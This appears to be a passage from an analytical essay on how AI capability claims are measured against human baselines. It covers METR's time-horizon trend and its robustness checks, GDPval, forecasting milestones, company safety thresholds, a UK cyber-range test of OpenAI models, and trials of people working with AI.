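Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive. Even in the original suite, researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new long tasks as estimates. When METR checked the accuracy of the earlier suite's lengths in March 2026, it found that about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's likely true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore easily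 take 10 hours or 160. The lengths listed for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high than too low, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

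One likely reason for the difference is that developers train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore not apply to work whose quality only a person can judge.

### How much the horizons change under other assumptions

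METR's analysis treats the length of each task as if it were known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took account of failed human attempts, tasks with few timings, and tasks whose length was only an estimate. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves moved much more. METR's own checks also found large changes:

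| Change to the analysis | Who tested it | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Include failed human attempts | ErnestScribbler | 28–47% longer |
| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | ErnestScribbler | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Use the ordinary average of human times | METR | About 25% longer |
| Fit a different curve | METR | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
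| Leave out tasks that are public | METR | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, little change for most models |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | METR | About 25–40% shorter for Opus 4.6 |

Some of these changes lengthen the horizon and others shorten it, so applying only one correction can easily make the estimate worse. METR considers the correction for noise especially uncertain, and thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these analysis choices.

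In one check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, though it had actually failed a few. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, so the predicted success rate stayed above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

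The 80% horizon is more disputed than the 50% one. Most of METR's alternative methods lengthen it, in some cases to twice the published value. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. Anyone who needs a reliable system should probably test it on their own tasks rather than rely on either estimate.

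Another concern is that human time may not measure how difficult a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead used a spline, a curve that can bend to follow the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI. Elsewhere it was close to METR's straight line.

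So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a steady rate would appear to speed up in the flat region and slow down after it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that temperature does, so whether AI is improving exponentially depends on the choice of scale.

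The time people spend on instructions may explain part of the flat region. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A short task that takes people twice as long as another may just have longer instructions. The best current models have horizons far above half an hour, so this problem affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part.

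### Why the doubling time is more secure

If every task's length is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the rate of growth is unchanged. Take three models, released four months apart, with horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If people really need 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, the true horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double every four months. What changes is the date at which the trend reaches a given length:

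shift in date = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about four months. Even if the 80% horizons are ten times too long, as the critic believes, it shifts by only about a year.

Random errors in individual task lengths also do little harm, because many of them cancel out. An error that grows with task length is more harmful, because it distorts the measured rate of progress. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, for example, progress could look slower than it is. Suppose two tasks would take an ordinary contractor one hour and eight hours, but someone who works twice as fast does the second, so METR records it as four hours. If models' horizons advance from the first task to the second in a year, they have doubled three times, or once every four months, but the chart would show only two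 doublings, or one every six months.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this error and has asked METR for the necessary data. Estimated task lengths could cause a similar problem in either direction. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks in the original suite had no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

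METR argues that even an error of this kind wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. That range contains about 13 doublings, so if the longest tasks were recorded at half their proper length, the long-run doubling time would be wrong by only about 8%. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one of the trend over the past year, which covers only three or four doublings and relies on the longest tasks. The error would therefore most affect forecasts that extrapolate from the most recent growth.

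### What forecasters can take from it

Predictions depend more on the choice of doubling time than on any one model's horizon. A horizon of five hours grows to about 16 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, and to about 50 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and put the 80th percentile at 40 hours. Less than two months later, after METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

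A forecaster can therefore use the trend to give a range of dates. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, or 167 hours, as an important threshold, and in 2025 their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. If the horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, it has to double about twice more. That would take about seven months at the recent rate and 14 months at the older one, so the date would fall between mid-2027 and early 2028. If the true horizon was half the 40-hour figure, the date would be one doubling time later.

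Reaching that threshold would not mean that AI could do any job that takes a person a month. All the tasks in METR's earlier suite were self-contained, whereas most projects of that length involve other people. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR found exponential growth in other domains too. However, a critic in Transformer argues that many of the human times in that comparison were guesses and that developers train models heavily for these benchmarks. If so, the trends could agree partly because they share errors.

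Data from inside AI companies now provide a more direct test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work with extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived them from a general index of benchmark scores, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Workers' familiarity with the project may account for much of the rest. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would produce a large gap by itself if the companies' figures refer to their own staff's working time.

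Naam's finding about growth is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, whereas a constant difference in context would shorten the horizons without slowing their growth. In earlier work, however, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Four months of one company's data can't settle the question, but a forecaster predicting the automation of real research should give that growth rate considerable weight as more months of data come in.

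## Judging a published claim and using it in policy

Forecasters can wait a few months for better data, but someone who has to approve a purchase or write a rule often has only the published claim. An omission should void that claim if it could have reversed the result and readers can't tell whether it did. If readers can still restate the result in more modest terms, the omission only narrows the claim.

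| Check | What the report should state | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who the people were, how many, and how the researchers chose them | Void, because "human-level" then refers to nobody in particular |
| Preparation | Practice, pay, and safeguards against using AI | Usually narrower; void if many people could have had a chatbot answer for them |
| Exposure | Whether either side could have seen the test | Void for a claim about learning or general ability; narrower for a claim about usefulness |
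| Conditions | Instructions, tools, time, harness and cost for each side | Void if unknown; narrower if known but unequal |
| Scoring | One rule for both sides, including for failures and repeated attempts | Void, unless readers can recalculate the scores |
| Uncertainty | Margins of error that cover people, questions and repeated runs | Narrower; void for a small lead if the numbers of people and questions are also missing |
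| Inference | Why the result should hold beyond the test | Drop the inference and keep the score |

Microsoft's diagnosis study passes this audit if readers narrow its claim. The company disclosed that the physicians had no books or search engines, so readers can restate the result as a comparison with physicians working from memory.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is a harder case, because it is much better designed than most, yet people still read too much into its scores. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly computer-based occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files to consult, and a finished piece of work such as a document or spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

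For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human work with the models' work without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and there are stronger models now.

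GDPval uses a well-chosen human population for comparison. The professionals had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and OpenAI also looked for a record of promotion and recognition. They were probably better than the typical person in their job, so a model that matches them may well outperform many of their colleagues. Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults for measuring general ability, but such a sample would have been far too weak a standard for professional work.

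Exposure is a bigger problem for the later scores than for the first ones. OpenAI published the requests and files for the 220 tasks, so newer models may have trained on them. Results on the unpublished tasks would help settle this.

The test conditions differed between models. OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, while the researchers used Claude through its ordinary app so that it could create files. Better instructions alone raised GPT-5's score by five points, so a gap of a few points between two models may come mostly from the test conditions.

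The scoring also needs care, because a tie counts in the model's favour. A model equal in quality to people would therefore score somewhat above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, for instance, it scores 55%. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and random disagreement pulls every score towards the middle. Graders may also have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

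The sample is large enough for an overall result but not for separate occupations. With 220 tasks, the margin of error on 47.6% could be as much as 6.6 points either way. Each occupation has only five tasks, far too few to tell whether a model matches accountants or nurses.

Many claims based on GDPval are weakest where they extend its results to whole jobs. Each request contains everything the model needs to know, whereas most jobs involve finding out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, special software or communication with other people. They also found that models did worse when the request gave less context.

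A win rate also counts every loss equally. Suppose a model saves a firm $400 of a professional's time on each task, but one result in 100 contains an unnoticed error that costs $50,000. The errors cost an average of $500 a task, so the firm loses money even if graders prefer the model's work 83% of the time.

Checking the work changes this calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model first and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. With one try, and ignoring the model's own time, the expected time is

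r + (1 − w)H

where r is the time needed to review the result, w is the chance that it is acceptable, and H is the time the task takes by hand. If H is seven hours, r is one hour and w is 50%, the professional spends 4.5 hours on average instead of seven. The model saves time whenever w is above r/H, or about 14% in this case. So a model can be worth using long before it matches a professional, provided that the reviewer catches the bad results.

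The evidence still supports the claim that, on self-contained computer tasks that someone else has already specified, professionals often judge leading models' work to be as good as an experienced colleague's. This should interest employers, but it doesn't mean AI can do 83% of anyone's job.

### People in forecasts

To avoid this gap between tasks and jobs, forecasters sometimes define a milestone by what an employer would choose. The AI Futures Project does this for AI research with its "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would keep it and dismiss its human software engineers if it had to choose between them.

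The project's "Superhuman AI Researcher" sets a higher standard. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In November, all of them forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

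This definition specifies the people and their tools, and it covers the whole job, including the judgement and teamwork that benchmarks leave out. But no company will face the choice, since it can keep both its researchers and its AI. Observers must therefore infer the answer from other measurements. The project once relied on the time horizons that Kwa and colleagues introduced. Lifland and colleagues now prefer the speed-up that engineers get from AI, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

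OpenAI's internal figures measure the work more directly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that this average hides large differences. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models.

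These figures measure how often agents succeed but don't compare them with people. The hours are estimates of how long a person would take, and a person might also fail some of the tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate will understate progress if they give better agents harder tasks, and overstate it if they learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

The condition "without human help" also matters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks overall, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

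### People in rules

Rules need more precise comparisons than forecasts do, because a company may have to stop or spend money when its model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI that "dramatically" accelerates AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. So the human baseline is the pace of research when people did nearly all of it.

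METR found that Anthropic's progress over the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as over the previous year. Cotra concludes that the threshold has probably been crossed, while Anthropic has said only that this may happen soon. But the policy's baseline is Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which may have been higher than the previous year's rate. If it was 20% higher, progress is now only about 1.7 times as fast as the baseline.

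How a rule words the causes matters just as much. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, so Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That would fall short of a rule that required AI alone to double the pace, but the overall acceleration may satisfy Anthropic's rule, which requires only a doubling for which AI is a plausible cause. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative.

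Other thresholds are defined with little reference to people. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*, OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity depends on whether a model can independently build new exploits against hardened real-world systems. That makes sense for a danger that doesn't depend on whether a person could do the same.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, refers to people indirectly, by listing the risk that a model could significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors who want to build chemical or biological weapons. Under the code, developers should define measurable levels of risk, but they can decide for themselves which actors to test and how large a change is significant.

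### Making a threshold testable

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026). The rule below is one way to test whether a system meets that definition. It needs specific numbers, but their exact values are a matter of judgement.

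| Part | OpenAI's definition | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| People | A skilled researcher | 40 machine-learning researchers with at least three years' paid experience, none of whom has worked on the projects |
| Tasks | Well-defined research tasks, some taking a few days | 200 private tasks, drawn at random from recent projects, with estimated lengths of two to four working days |
| Tools | Not specified | The same brief, code, documents and computing budget for both sides; no AI agents for the people |
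| Direction | Under human direction | At most 30 minutes of human help per task for the AI |
| Cost | Not specified | The AI's cost per accepted result, including failures, direction and checking, is no higher than the people's |
| Reliability | "Can carry out" | Blind reviewers accept the AI's work at a rate no more than 10 points below the people's, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval |

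If the AI and the people get different results on 30% of the tasks, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about 7.6 points. A system that did as well as people in the test would pass, but one that finished three points behind would fail, because a true gap of more than 10 points would still be possible.

At $150 an hour and 24 hours a task, one human attempt at each of the 200 tasks would cost $720,000. That is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains leading models. The test couldn't rule out rare disasters, because an AI that made no serious errors in 200 tasks could still have a true error rate as high as about 1.5%. A rule about serious errors would need a separate test that concentrates on situations where they are likely.

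### A hacking test without defenders

A precise threshold can still mislead if the test conditions differ from the conditions in which the danger would arise. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by its designers.

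*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. Twelve successes out of 12 is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, since even a model with a true rate of 78% would manage it only about one time in 20. But all the runs used the same network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed against others.

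Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions that limit the result:

- The network had automatic security controls, but no security team watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.
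- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and so was internet access.

The lack of defenders matters most for conclusions about risk, because a security team would have many chances to notice a 15-hour attack. Suppose a team had a 10% chance of detecting and stopping the attack in each hour. A 15.4-hour attack would then succeed only about 20% of the time. But at $168 an attempt, each success would cost an attacker only about $840 on average. The lack of defenders therefore weakens the claim that the model can break into a real company, but it doesn't make the result reassuring.

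The foothold matters for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold because one way a model can meet it is to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The institute thinks its results support that rating. The models had no passwords and still had to find their own way through the network, but they skipped part of the work of getting in. The institute plans to test entry from outside separately, which should show whether the models can do that part too.

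Other conditions may have made the models look less capable than they are. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and more time or better instructions might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. With the safeguards off, the test is a reasonable guide to what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, but not to what an ordinary customer could do.

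No people attempted Zero Energy, so the result doesn't support any claim about human-level hacking. Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months people had spent building the network, but building a network is a different task from breaking into it. A useful human baseline would come from professional security testers with the same starting access. It should exclude staff from SpecterOps, the firm that helped build the network, because they may already know how it is set up.

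### Testing people and AI together

All these tests measure what AI does alone, or nearly alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should put more effort into testing people who work with AI. They think benchmarks steer AI development, and testing AI against people encourages companies to build AI that replaces workers. They would rather ask how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it.

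They also argue that solo tests miss useful abilities, such as asking good questions or admitting uncertainty. In one study they cite, improving an AI's solo accuracy could make a person and the AI less effective together, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues' method is easier to accept than their prediction about its effects. Companies have strong reasons to automate work whatever researchers measure, and a test of teams could even show that the person adds nothing. But someone who wants to know whether a tool will help nurses has to test nurses with the tool. Kulveit and colleagues suggest keeping solo tests for quick screening, using simulated users to refine a design, and testing with real people when a system is close to release.

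A proposed first study would have programmers fix real faults in open-source software. It would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand work to AI and review it later. Researchers would record how many faults each group fixed, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test people without AI before and after the session, because comparing finished work can't show whether working with AI improved or weakened people's own skills.

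The main objections are cost and the variation between people. Results also depend on participants' skill at using AI, so a trial with inexperienced users could make a powerful tool look useless. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers need to measure this skill first.

They also say that testing AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse. That is true when a person supplies something the AI lacks, such as the ability to do physical laboratory work, but a person can also make the results worse. In the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians with AI help scored below the leading models working alone. A regulator therefore can't assume that testing AI alone, or testing people with AI, shows the worst case.

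In the best-known trial of people with AI in this area, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

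This is better evidence about novices than any written biology test, because knowing a procedure is different from carrying it out. But so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected it only about one time in four. The trial also tested models from mid-2025 and people without training, so it can't show that current models are safe, or that they wouldn't help a trained biologist.

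For a rule about whether AI lowers the barriers to making weapons, a randomised trial of this kind is still the right design, because the question is what people can do with AI that they couldn't do otherwise. The participants have to come from the group policymakers are worried about, and the trial has to be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter. A rule about AI that attacks networks or conducts research by itself needs a test of the AI alone under realistic conditions, because adding a person would obscure what the AI can do by itself. An employer considering replacing staff needs to compare the AI's work with theirs, as GDPval does, and with what the same staff produce when they have the AI.
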